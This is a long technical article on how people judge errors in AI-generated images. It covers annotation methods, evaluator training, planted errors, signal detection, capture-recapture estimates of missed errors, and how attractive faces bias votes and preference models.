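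Painted area is a poor score for comparing models, however, because a blurry patch of wall can count for more than a sixth finger. The four models in the later evaluation scored between 0.995 and 0.998 out of 1. Eldesokey and colleagues take this as a sign that recent models have largely closed the gap in such errors, but a model could put an extra finger in every image and still score 0.999. Counting the errors and rating how serious each one is would distinguish the models better. The share of images that some evaluators marked and others left blank would be a more useful measure of disagreement.

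Evaluators also can't easily use a brush to mark something that isn't there, such as a finger or a bicycle pedal. Eldesokey and colleagues list missing objects and parts among the failures their method doesn't fully capture. A button labelled "something is missing" would be simple to add.

### Checking lettering word by word

Lettering is easier to check than most details because the prompt often specifies the exact text. Eldesokey and colleagues had the same six people use three methods to judge lettering in images from 30 other prompts.

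| Method | Krippendorff's alpha | Extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text correct, yes or no? | 0.63 | 28.75% |
| Score on a scale | 0.81 | 18.75% |
| Word by word | 0.89 | 3.9% |

In the word-by-word check, the screen shows each requested word as a tile, and the evaluator marks it as correct or incorrect. A missing word counts as incorrect. There are also tiles for the gaps between words and at the ends of the sentence, which the evaluator marks if the image has extra or repeated text there. The score is

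$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\max(0,\; N_{\text{correct words}} - N_{\text{marked gaps}})}{N_{\text{requested words}}}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a sign that reads OPEN 24 HOURS, and the image says OPEN OPEN 24 HUORS. Two of the three words are correct, and subtracting one for the extra OPEN gives an accuracy of (2 − 1)/3, or 33%. If evaluators were only asked whether the text is correct, yes or no, this sign would get the same result as gibberish.

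The figures for extreme disagreement are again hard to compare, because a single dissenter among the six counts as extreme on a yes-or-no question, but in the word-by-word check people can disagree about one word in a long sentence without reaching the threshold. The confidence intervals for the scale and the word-by-word check also overlap. But when the researchers treated each tile as a separate yes-or-no judgment, alpha was 0.96, which is strong evidence that people can make these small decisions consistently.

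The method also makes evaluators look at every requested word, which neither a vote nor a brush does. It doesn't check lettering that nobody requested, such as a garbled shop sign behind the woman in the taxi picture. To catch such errors, evaluators need an instruction to mark any other text they can't read.

To judge some details, evaluators also need to know what the real thing looks like. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked about landmarks, artistic styles and named products or characters, people answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing three reference pictures beside the image cut this to 2.5% and raised alpha from 0.47 to 0.57. Reference pictures might also help people who have never held a tennis racket notice slack strings, although the study didn't test ordinary objects.

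### Agreement and missed errors

High agreement doesn't prove that evaluators found the errors, because people also agree when they all miss the same one. If six people overlook a merged strap and leave the image unmarked, their annotations match perfectly.

Alpha can be high even when evaluators miss many errors. Suppose half of the errors in a set of images are obvious and half are subtle, and each evaluator marks 95% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones. Two evaluators will agree on any given error about 90% of the time, because both marked it or both missed it. Alpha across these errors would be about 0.81, close to the figure for painting in the KAUST study, yet each evaluator would have missed half of the errors. More evaluators of the same kind would mostly mark the same errors.

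Shared habits can also produce false alarms. Liang and colleagues collected one of the largest sets of marked errors, on about 18,000 images, mostly from versions of Stable Diffusion that are now old. They found that their evaluators marked faces and hands more than necessary. They attribute this to faces and hands having more errors than other parts of these images, and to people naturally paying more attention to them. They gave the evaluators frequent feedback to make them less fussy about faces and hands, and they consider the remaining problem minor. But high agreement between evaluators doesn't rule out false alarms, because three people can all mark the same normal hand.

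Their procedure is otherwise a good model for collecting error marks. The 27 evaluators trained with written definitions and 4 to 10 examples of each kind of error. The definitions covered distorted, missing or extra body parts, distorted objects, nonsensical text, unrealistic scenes and excessive blur. For most of these, a feature didn't count as an error if the prompt had asked for it. Three people judged each image. They clicked on the errors before giving scores from 1 to 5, so that the scores would reflect what they had marked.

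Each click stood for a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. On a 1,024-pixel square, the disc is about 100 pixels across and covers 0.8% of the image, enough to cover a small hand. Liang and colleagues chose clicks over drawn boxes because clicks are much faster. Clicks are less precise, though, since one disc can cover both a bad finger and the ring on it. A click also gives a tiny error the same weight as a larger one, which helps when the aim is to count errors.

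Scores from 1 to 5 were also more consistent here than in the KAUST study. The three evaluators' scores were within one point of each other for about 85% of images, compared with 38% for the six evaluators at KAUST. The difference is partly because six people are more likely than three to include an outlier, and older models' errors may be easier to judge. But training and marking errors before scoring probably helped, so a 1-to-5 scale doesn't have to produce a low alpha.

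The annotation took about 3,000 hours, or roughly 200 seconds each time someone judged an image, including the time spent marking mismatches with the prompt and giving four separate scores. An ordinary vote takes only a few seconds, so most operators could mark only a sample of their images. They would also need images with planted errors to find out how many errors the annotators miss.

### Magnified and alternating images

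Engineers who test image compression have a similar problem because they need to rank methods whose faults are barely visible. A compressed photograph can look identical to the original until someone enlarges it, so the engineers exaggerate the faults before showing them.

In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, Men, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to make image damage easier to see. They enlarged the image, increased the difference between each pixel and the same pixel in the original, or alternated the damaged image with the original in the same place eight times a second. Alternation makes damaged areas flicker while undamaged areas look still. Evaluators saw two damaged versions of a photograph and judged which looked more like the original or, with alternation, which flickered more. The researchers knew the right answers because they had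 set the amount of damage themselves.

| Display | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the original in the middle | 77.0% | 2.3 seconds |
| Enlarged | 80.0% | 2.2 seconds |
| Alternating | 84.7% | 2.2 seconds |
| Enlarged and alternating | 88.0% | 2.0 seconds |

Guessing would give 50%, so these gains are larger than they look. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't see the difference, they saw it in 54% of ordinary comparisons and 76% of enlarged, alternating ones. They also answered the latter slightly faster. Men and colleagues point out that with alternation, people don't have to compare two pictures from memory, and that human vision is very sensitive to change.

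The JPEG AIC-3 testing method grew out of these displays. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that doubles the image's size, doubles the pixel differences and alternates ten times a second. Two flickering images appear side by side for eight seconds, and the evaluator picks the one that flickers more or answers "not sure".

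Exaggerated faults don't show how much the damage would bother an ordinary viewer, which is the same difficulty as with error-hunting evaluators. Testolina and colleagues handle it with a smaller test on unexaggerated images, in which people press a button to switch between the compressed image and the original. They then fit a curve that converts the exaggerated scores to the ordinary scale:

$$y = ax + bx^2$$

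Here $x$ is the score from the exaggerated display and $y$ is the estimated score under ordinary viewing. Scores from the exaggerated display were about twice as large as those from ordinary viewing and, after conversion, about twice as precise. The values of $a$ and $b$ varied with the photograph and the compression method, so no single conversion works for every case.

Alternating two images or amplifying their differences works only when the images are nearly identical, and two text-to-image models don't produce nearly identical images. Their pictures of the woman and the taxi will differ in pose, street, light and almost every pixel. When the pictures alternate, everything flickers, so the sixth finger doesn't stand out. Amplifying differences also requires an original to subtract, and a prompt has no correct original. The published standard, ISO's *Subjective quality assessment of high-fidelity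 images* (2026), covers distortions from compression but not necessarily other kinds, such as rendering faults.

Enlargement can be used on any image, but in Men and colleagues' experiment it added only three correct answers per hundred on its own. The damage in that experiment was mostly spread over the whole picture. Enlargement may help more with generated images, where an error can be small and local, such as a sixth finger, and evaluators can miss it entirely at normal size.

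Alternating displays are useful when models edit the same photograph. If the instruction was to change a jacket from blue to red, the face and background should stay still when the edited version alternates with the original. Any flicker there reveals an unwanted change, such as a slightly different nose, that evaluators could easily miss with the images side by side. The jacket will flicker whether the model drew it well or badly, so evaluators still have to inspect it as usual.

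## Choosing evaluators and measuring what they miss

An evaluator who has never held a tennis racket may miss slack strings even when given a large picture, plenty of time and a question about mistakes. A tennis player would probably spot them at once. Whether the operator should recruit tennis players depends on who will look at the finished pictures. Tennis players are the right judges for a racket maker's catalogue, but ordinary shoppers are better for a cereal advertisement that includes a racket.

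### Volunteers, crowd workers, annotators and experts

The costs in this table assume pay of $10 an hour, 6 seconds per vote, and 200 seconds per image, which is how long Liang and colleagues' annotators needed to mark errors and score the image. No published study appears to have shown the same errors to all four groups, so the third column is partly inference.

| Evaluators | Whose judgment they represent | What they are likely to notice | Cost |
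|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on a public site | People who like trying out image models | Whether they got what they asked for, and obvious faults | No wages, but little control over screens or viewing time |
| Crowd workers | The general public, roughly | Faces, hands and the overall look | About 2 cents a vote |
| Trained annotators | A quality inspector | The error types in their instructions | About 56 cents an image |
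| Domain experts | Specialists and professional buyers | Errors in their own subject | At least as much as annotators |

Crowd votes are quick to collect. Rapidata gathered its 2 million in a few days, according to Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen. But the votes may come with very little information about the voters. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026), which used Rapidata votes to test AI models as stand-ins for human viewers, reports that the votes have no voter identifier. At most, they include a country, a language and a reliability score from the platform, and about half include no information about the voter. An outsider can't tell how many people cast a set of votes, or whether those people resemble the intended customers.

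The experts hired for *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) earned about $10 an hour, similar to crowd workers elsewhere. All 15 had professional experience in photography, AI images and visual quality. Their work still cost about $15,000 for some 1,500 hours. Working in a laboratory with 4K monitors, they wrote detailed test questions about images, handled at most 30 images a day, and had at least three colleagues review each annotation. A creative director or a surgeon would presumably charge far more.

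What experts notice depends on their field. *Organic or Diffused* (2024), a study of how well people recognize AI-generated art, explains that artists look for inconsistent technique and flaws in logic or composition. Outside their field, experts may be no better than anyone else. For example, the computer vision and machine learning graduates who evaluated images for Eldesokey and colleagues mostly needed reference pictures to judge landmarks and artistic styles.

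More experience doesn't always help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 US intelligence analysts to tell generated images from real photographs. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics got 62.7% right, those with less than a year of it 74.5%, and those with more than a year 73.9%. Each group had only about ten people, so these figures are rough.

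Some companies now advertise rankings by professionals. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, describes a blind test that Everypixel ran in August 2026. Thirteen production professionals made 863 choices across 48 commercial scenes, comparing three models and real photographs. GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall, but the direct comparison between the two showed no clear winner. Everypixel has a commercial interest in such tests because it offers the models through its own app, and the article links to them.

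Four contestants make six pairings, and three choices per pairing in each of 48 scenes would make 864, one more than the reported total. If that was the design, each pairing received about 144 choices, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the same 13 people made all the choices and the habits of two or three of them could shift the result. An earlier test, Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark*, had only four reviewers and 34 images. Professionals like these can judge whether a picture is fit for a campaign, but readers can't tell from their job titles how many errors they notice.

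### What training adds

Most experiments on training measure whether people get better at telling generated images from real ones. This is only indirect evidence that they would spot an error such as a merged strap. In one of the largest experiments, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel recruited 1,200 people in the United States, gave most of them one of five short lessons, and tested everyone on ten generated images and five photographs. The table shows the average share of images people identified correctly.

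| Lesson | Generated images, same day | Real photographs, same day | Generated images, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Feedback on right and wrong answers | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |

The other two lessons, a game and an explanation of how image generators work, brought no reliable gain, and neither did feedback alone. An operator who opens a session with practice pairs should therefore show evaluators where the error is as well as tell them whether they were right.

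Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more suspicious of real photographs, but their data are inconclusive for the illustrated tips. Accuracy on photographs was 4 points lower in that group, and the confidence interval includes a drop of up to 9 points.

After two weeks, none of the groups did reliably better than the people who had no lesson. In a second study, with 600 people, those given the illustrated tips still led by 8.6 points after two weeks, down from 12.6 on the first day. The benefit probably shrinks over time but doesn't disappear.

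Training on a particular generator's errors seems to work better than general training. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. About half watched a five-minute video about errors from all five, and the rest watched a shorter one about the generator they would be tested on. Both groups also did practice questions with explanations. In the GPT-5 test, accuracy on single images rose from 82.0% to 93.9% after the specific training, but only from 75.1% to 75.7% after the general training. The general training also made people call more real photographs fake in the tests for three of the five generators, while the specific training had no measurable effect of that kind.

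Five months later, 342 of the participants came back, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main follow-up test reused the images from the earlier test, and people who had found the task hard may have been less likely to return. Participants also did about as well on new images, but Guo and colleagues didn't test that result formally. The study also had no untrained group, so some of the original gain may have come from practice.

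Evaluators trained on model A's typical errors will catch more of A's errors than of B's, which will bias the comparison in B's favour. The training examples should therefore come from both models in similar numbers.

The intelligence analysts also received a 30-minute training talk with 50 generated images and 7 real ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues report that it raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly through fewer false alarms on real photographs. Their figures suggest that the gain was smaller and of a different kind. One group of analysts judged image set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. The 9 points is the difference between the two groups' improvements. Both groups had the training, so that difference mainly shows that one set was harder than the other.

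Averaging the two groups removes the effect of the sets. One group went from 72% to 73% and the other from 68% to 78%, so the average gain was about 5.5 points. The gain was about 8 points on generated images and 3 on real photographs. The analysts took the second test right after the talk, so nobody knows how long the gain lasted.

It is therefore worth giving people who will mark errors half an hour of training on illustrated examples, including some images without errors. A refresher every two weeks is a reasonable precaution. People whose votes are meant to represent ordinary customers should not have the training, because customers won't have had it.

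### Why attention checks don't measure noticing

An attention check is a question whose answer should be obvious to anyone paying attention. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to judge whether generated images were harmful, and included five plainly harmless ones as checks, such as an ordinary photo of an Irish dog. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using questions with highly certain answers as checks in preference voting. Other studies filter answers by behaviour. *SIPO* (2025) discarded answers from people who chose the same side almost every time, and *TangPoetryBench* (2026) also screened response times.

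These filters catch people who click without looking, but not careful evaluators who overlook a sixth finger. Attention checks need pairs with an obvious answer, and a pair that differs only in a sixth finger doesn't have one.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can pass attention checks and still fail to spot generated faces. The checks put an object such as a chair or a lamp among the faces, and the study kept only people who passed at least three of the five. Shown a real face beside one from StyleGAN3, an older generator, ordinary participants picked out the generated face just 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Apparently the generated faces looked more real to them than the real ones. A new group given five minutes of training scored 48%.

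Super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces, scored 54% without training. They again did better than ordinary participants in a version of the test that showed one face at a time, but 27 of 90 super-recognizers failed the attention checks, compared with 13 of 74 crowd workers, so the checks removed a larger share of the better observers. This may be due to chance, since super-recognizers failed less often than crowd workers in the other three versions.

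Statistical corrections for unreliable evaluators have a similar weakness. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add a quality score $q_r$ for each evaluator $r$ to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P_r(i \text{ beats } j) = \tfrac{1}{2} + q_r\left(B_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ under the ordinary formula. The evaluator makes an informed choice with probability $q_r$ and otherwise picks at random. Someone who carefully compares the light in two pictures but misses the extra finger is neither informed nor guessing, but will get a high $q_r$ for agreeing with everyone else who missed it. Suppose a model makes beautiful pictures with bad hands. Of 100 evaluators, 90 overlook the hands and nearly always vote for the model, while the ten who notice them vote against it. The formula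 with $q_r$ will treat the ten evaluators' disagreement as guessing and give their votes less weight.

Aczel and colleagues also describe evaluators who had passed tests of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality. Such tests are worth copying because they remove people who couldn't see a faint detail on their screens, but they don't show whether the remaining evaluators look for such details. The rating company Mabyduck, which sells this kind of analysis, employed two of the researchers during the work and paid for that user study.

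### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure misses is to put known errors into images and count how many an evaluator reports. A retoucher edits a clean image, for example by adding a finger, merging a strap into a jacket or garbling a word on a sign. Evaluators then click on anything that looks wrong, and only a click on the planted error counts as a catch.

If an evaluator catches 18 of 50 planted errors, the noticing rate is 36% and the miss rate 64%. Another 50 errors of the same kind would give a slightly different result. The usual formula for the range, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

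$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.36$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is about 24% to 50%, so this evaluator may be missing anywhere from half to three-quarters of such errors. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 350 planted errors. Showing the same 50 errors to more people helps less, because those errors could all be unusually easy or hard to spot.

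The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. A retoucher will tend to add well-known errors, such as extra fingers, and may leave a blurred edge that gives them away. In the experiment on locally edited images described earlier, people caught fewer edits once the researchers had removed faint traces elsewhere in the picture. The operator can instead use errors that careful inspectors have already found in the models' own output. These carry no traces of retouching, but they leave out whatever the inspectors missed.

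People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so a test with a planted error in every second image will overstate how much evaluators notice in ordinary voting. If only one image in twenty contains a planted error, 50 errors require 1,000 images, or about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each. That is too long for one person, but twenty evaluators can split the images, which gives the operator the group's noticing rate but not each person's. Evaluators should cast any ordinary votes before this test, just as they should before answering questions about errors.

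### Sensitivity and false alarms

A person who marks every hand as faulty will catch every faulty hand, so the operator mixes clean images with the planted faulty ones and counts false alarms. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, combines the detection rate and the false alarm rate into one measure of how well someone can tell faulty images from clean ones.

The theory assumes that every image gives the evaluator some impression that something is wrong. The strength of the impression varies from image to image along a bell curve, and it is stronger on average when there really is an error. The evaluator reports an error whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages for faulty and clean images, measured in standard deviations:

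$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of planted errors that the evaluator catches, $F$ is the share of clean images in which they report an error, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If the evaluator who caught 36% of the errors also reported errors in 10% of clean images, the two positions are −0.36 and −1.28, so $d'$ is about 0.92. A $d'$ of zero would mean the evaluator reports errors just as often in clean images as in faulty ones.

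A second evaluator who catches 60% of the errors but raises false alarms on 25% of clean images has a $d'$ of 0.93, almost the same as the first evaluator's. The second evaluator sees errors about as well as the first but is more willing to report them.

The same formula helps in judging training. In the intelligence analysts' test, $d'$ rose by 0.36 with no measurable change in their readiness to call an image generated, so they got better at telling generated images from real ones. The averages in Geissler and colleagues' main study imply that $d'$ was about 1.28 without a lesson and 1.49 with the illustrated tips. Some of the 13-point gain on generated images seems to have come from people answering "fake" more readily.

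If a supposedly clean image contains a natural error that nobody recorded, an evaluator who correctly spots it is scored as raising a false alarm. Using real photographs as the clean images avoids most of this problem, but they may differ from generated images in other ways. Small tests are also imprecise. With 50 images containing planted errors and 50 clean images, the 95% interval around 0.92 runs from about 0.3 to 1.5.

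The bell curves behind $d'$ may not suit fine-detail errors either. An evaluator who never looked at the hand has no impression of it, so being readier to report errors won't help them find a sixth finger. The operator should therefore publish the catch rate and the false-alarm rate alongside $d'$.

### Two independent inspectors

Planted errors don't show how many natural errors a set of images contains. Counting those requires several people to inspect the images independently, and the count depends on how the operator combines their marks. In *AGIDefect-4K* (2026), a collection of images with marked defects, at least three people marked each faulty image, a panel of three experts discarded unreasonable marks, and all the remaining marks counted. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) used majority vote and expert validation to settle the marks.

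If each person has a 36% chance of noticing a given error, at least one of three people will find it 74% of the time, but at least two will find it only 30% of the time. A majority vote would therefore discard most of the subtle errors that anyone found. The expert panel matters because keeping every mark also keeps every false alarm.

We can estimate how many errors everyone misses from the overlap between the errors two inspectors find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

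Suppose the first inspector finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second inspector found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If the second inspector finds half of all errors, then the 30 on that list are half of the total, and there are about 60. In general,

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two inspectors' counts and $m$ is the number in common. Together the inspectors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so both of them missed about 10. With counts this small, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 50 to 70, which means they may have missed almost none or as many as 20.

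The estimate is too low when some errors are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and two inspectors who, like the evaluators in the earlier example, each find 95% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones. Each finds about 50 errors, with about 45 in common. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 45, or about 56 errors in all. Together the inspectors find 55 errors and miss 45, but the formula implies that they miss only one.

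Making a separate estimate for each type of error, such as hands, straps and lettering, reduces this bias, but some remains because some hands are harder to judge than others. Choosing inspectors who search differently also helps, for example an illustrator and a product engineer, or a person and a program. But if one inspector checks only people and the other only objects, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

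False alarms also raise the estimate, because two people rarely mark the same false error. If five marks on each list in the first example were false alarms, the correct estimate would be 35 × 25 / 20, or about 44 errors instead of 60. Someone therefore has to check the marks before calculating the estimate, and decide whether two clicks on the same hand refer to one error or two.

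## What sways votes when errors go unseen

An evaluator who misses an error, such as a sixth finger, must choose between the pictures for other reasons, and one of these may be an attractive face. In a study by Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett of the University of Southampton, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, participants ranked real photographs, believing them to be AI-generated. Real photographs contain no generation errors, so the participants were in much the same position as an evaluator who has missed every error in two generated pictures.

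### Ranking faces for quality

Each of the 47 participants ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in each set came from a collection of celebrity photographs, and two came from a generator trained on that collection. One group ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

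The researchers then looked only at the two real photographs in each set. For each participant, they calculated how much more attractive the higher-ranked photograph was rated than the lower-ranked one, on average. This average would be close to zero if looks had no bearing on the rankings, but it was above zero in both groups (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). Faces that people found trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. There was no such tendency for familiar faces.

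Ranking handsome faces higher is hardly a mistake in the aesthetic group, because those participants were asked what they liked. It matters more that the fidelity group did the same when asked about quality, since a handsome face doesn't make a photograph sharper or more lifelike. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one good trait raises people's opinion of unrelated ones.

Attractiveness mattered more in the aesthetic group than in the fidelity group (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity may reduce the halo effect without removing it. But the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants who spent longer on the survey also showed less bias, but that difference was not statistically significant.

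### Testing the 124-point lead

To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers treated the real photographs and the generated faces as two competing models. From each set they took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, and used the participants' rankings to pick the winner. Then they repeated the comparison with the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face. The table shows the generated faces' lead in Elo points.

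| Match-up | Mean attractiveness, real | Mean attractiveness, generated | Lead, fidelity group | Lead, aesthetic group | Lead, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real, more attractive generated | 34.1 | 67.9 | 117 | 131 | 124 |
| More attractive real, less attractive generated | 63.5 | 53.7 | 3 | −24 | −12 |

A 124-point lead means winning about two-thirds of the votes. In the reverse match-up, the real faces led by only 12 points, which means winning about 52% of the votes, and in the fidelity group they were slightly behind.

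The two match-ups are not mirror images, because the gap in attractiveness was 33.8 points in the first and only 9.8 in the second. Participants found the generated faces more attractive on average (60.8 against 48.8), which left less room for a gap in favour of the real ones. A rough way to allow for this is to draw a straight line through the two results. If $g$ is the attractiveness advantage of the generated faces, their lead $L$ is

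$$L \approx 19 + 3.1\,g$$

With a 33.8-point advantage, the real faces would lead by about 86 points. Two data points can't show whether the relationship is a straight line, but when Mannering and colleagues repeated the simulation for many sizes of gap, the real faces' rating generally rose as they became relatively more attractive. The unequal gaps therefore explain much of the difference between 124 and 12.

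The line also suggests that generated faces would lead by 19 points if both sides were equally attractive. That would be surprising if people could see that the photographs were more faithful, as the researchers assume. But with 47 people ranking 20 sets, each match-up has only 940 votes, so the margin of error on the 19 points is about 18 even if every vote was independent. By the same calculation, the real faces, which led by 12 points, could be anywhere from 34 points ahead to 11 points behind.

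The paper gives a much smaller standard error of 0.6 points for each rating, but this measures only how much the ratings vary across 10,000 simulated orderings of the same votes. The order affects the ratings because the paper uses Elo, the chess rating method that Chatbot Arena abandoned. Running more simulations would shrink the standard error further without adding any information about how other people would vote.

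A more serious problem is that the people who rated the faces for attractiveness had already ranked them. Someone who has just put a face first may rate it as more attractive to be consistent. The simulation is especially vulnerable to this because the ratings also determined which faces went into each match-up. If a participant preferred a generated face for its soft light and then rated it highly for looks, the simulation would be more likely to pick that face as the attractive one, and its win would look like a win for attractiveness. Having a separate group rate the faces would solve this.

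The photographs may also have differed in quality. Flattering light and sharp focus make both a photograph and the person in it look better. None of the real photographs was labeled "blurry" in the original collection, but a yes-or-no label can't rule out smaller differences.

The researchers present the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness in leaderboards rather than a measurement of one. Many prompts involve no faces, and the faces two models generate from the same prompt will rarely differ in attractiveness by as much as 34 points on average. But at 3.1 Elo points per point of attractiveness, a model whose faces were only 5 points more attractive would still gain about 16 Elo points on portraits, four times the gap between the top two models in Arena's Art category.

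### Preference models that learn from votes

If voters favour attractive faces, a preference model trained on their votes should learn to do the same. Mannering and colleagues tested five such models with 100 face images. They used software to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as a pointed nose or rosy cheeks, one at a time, producing 16,000 edited images. Then they calculated how closely the strength of each edit correlated with the models' scores.

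| Preference model | Correlation of "attractive" with the score | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Neither of the two control programs, which were not trained on votes about generated images, had "attractive" among its top five attributes. ImageReward showed the weakest effect, possibly because its training votes came from people whose instructions stressed fidelity and match with the prompt more than personal taste. That explanation fits the difference between the two groups of participants, but the preference models also differ in other ways.

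An edit that makes a face more attractive may also smooth the skin or blur the background, so the researchers checked HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two collections with attractiveness labels. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the labels in both collections, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

The researchers also built an example from an attractive face that Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, had generated with misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and overly smooth skin. They blurred this picture and asked GPT-Image-2, a 2026 model, to restore it as an unattractive face. The result had no obvious errors, but all four preference models they tried scored the older model's picture higher. HPSv2.1, for example, gave it 0.30 and the newer picture 0.26. This is only one pair, chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals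 happen.

The effect is smaller in more ordinary use. The researchers generated 50,000 faces with five generators and scored how well each one matched its prompt. Correlations between predicted attractiveness and this score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. For FLUX.2, one of the newer generators, no correlation was above 0.19.

Even a weak bias can grow when developers train or steer a generator to score well. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α made faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When researchers adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score, the score went up, but the average attractiveness also rose to 0.87 and the pictures stopped matching the prompt.

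Votes and training may therefore reinforce each other. Voters favour attractive faces, preference models learn this from their votes, and developers use those models to train generators whose faces then win more votes. At least 10 of the 18 open-weight models on Arena's image leaderboard in August 2026 had been trained on human preferences in some form, though not necessarily with these preference models.

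Mannering and colleagues reduced the bias by adding to each score a correction based on the face's predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. An operator could correct votes in a similar way by adding an attractiveness term to the Bradley-Terry fit, as Arena did for position. This is riskier than correcting for position, which is unrelated to image quality. Distorted eyes make a face both less attractive and worse drawn, so the correction would remove some of the credit a model deserves for drawing eyes properly. It would also be wrong for prompts that ask for a beautiful person.

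### Scoring six attributes and an overall winner

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) tried to find out which qualities go with an overall preference. More than 40 AI researchers each compared about 30 pairs of images from over a dozen open models. One person judged each pair, rating which image was better overall and on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects. The five-step scale ran from "significantly better" for one image to "significantly better" for the other.

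Two of the definitions differ from what their names suggest. "Anatomy" included the shape of objects as well as bodies, so a melted strap would count. "Artifacts" meant stray sparkles and unfinished patches, and excluded deformed objects.

Aesthetics, anatomy, artifacts, style and composition all correlated strongly with the overall verdict, but the presence of the requested objects did not. Anatomy and artifacts were only weakly related to each other, so evaluators seem to have treated them as separate kinds of fault.

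Images with better anatomy also tended to win overall, but this correlation has at least three possible causes. Evaluators may have noticed a bad hand and counted it against the image. They may have liked one image more and then rated it higher on everything, a halo effect. Or some models may be better than others at both hands and lighting.

The last explanation is plausible here because the models ranged from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3. Suppose half the pairs compare a strong model with a weak one, and the strong model's picture always has both better light and better hands. In the other half, the models are equally good, and light and hands vary independently. If evaluators based their overall verdict on the light alone, the quality of the hands would still correlate with that verdict at 0.5.

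The scores also reflect only the errors that evaluators noticed. Evaluators often answered "not relevant" for artifacts when they saw none in either picture, so excluding those answers from the correlation would also exclude pairs in which they missed an error.

People can miss bad anatomy even when it is the only thing they are asked to judge. In a separate test by Parthasarathy and colleagues, one evaluator looked at computer-rendered human figures, half of them with impossible joints, and classified 78% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On images that tested whether one object was above, below or beside another, the human score was 99%.

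An operator can separate the three explanations by taking two copies of one picture and adding a sixth finger to one of them. One group of evaluators then judges which copy has better lighting, and another chooses which copy it prefers overall. If the first group favours the five-fingered copy, it is showing a halo effect, because the lighting is identical. If the second group favours that copy, the extra finger is reducing votes for the other one. Differences between models can't explain either result, since both copies came from the same model.

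### Colour, contrast and sharpness

Vivid colours may not always win votes. Lin, Mottaghi and Shams (2023) had people rate photographs in colour and in black and white, and colour seems to have strengthened whatever response the subject produced. According to the abstract of *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*, colour made pleasant photographs more pleasant and unpleasant ones more unpleasant.

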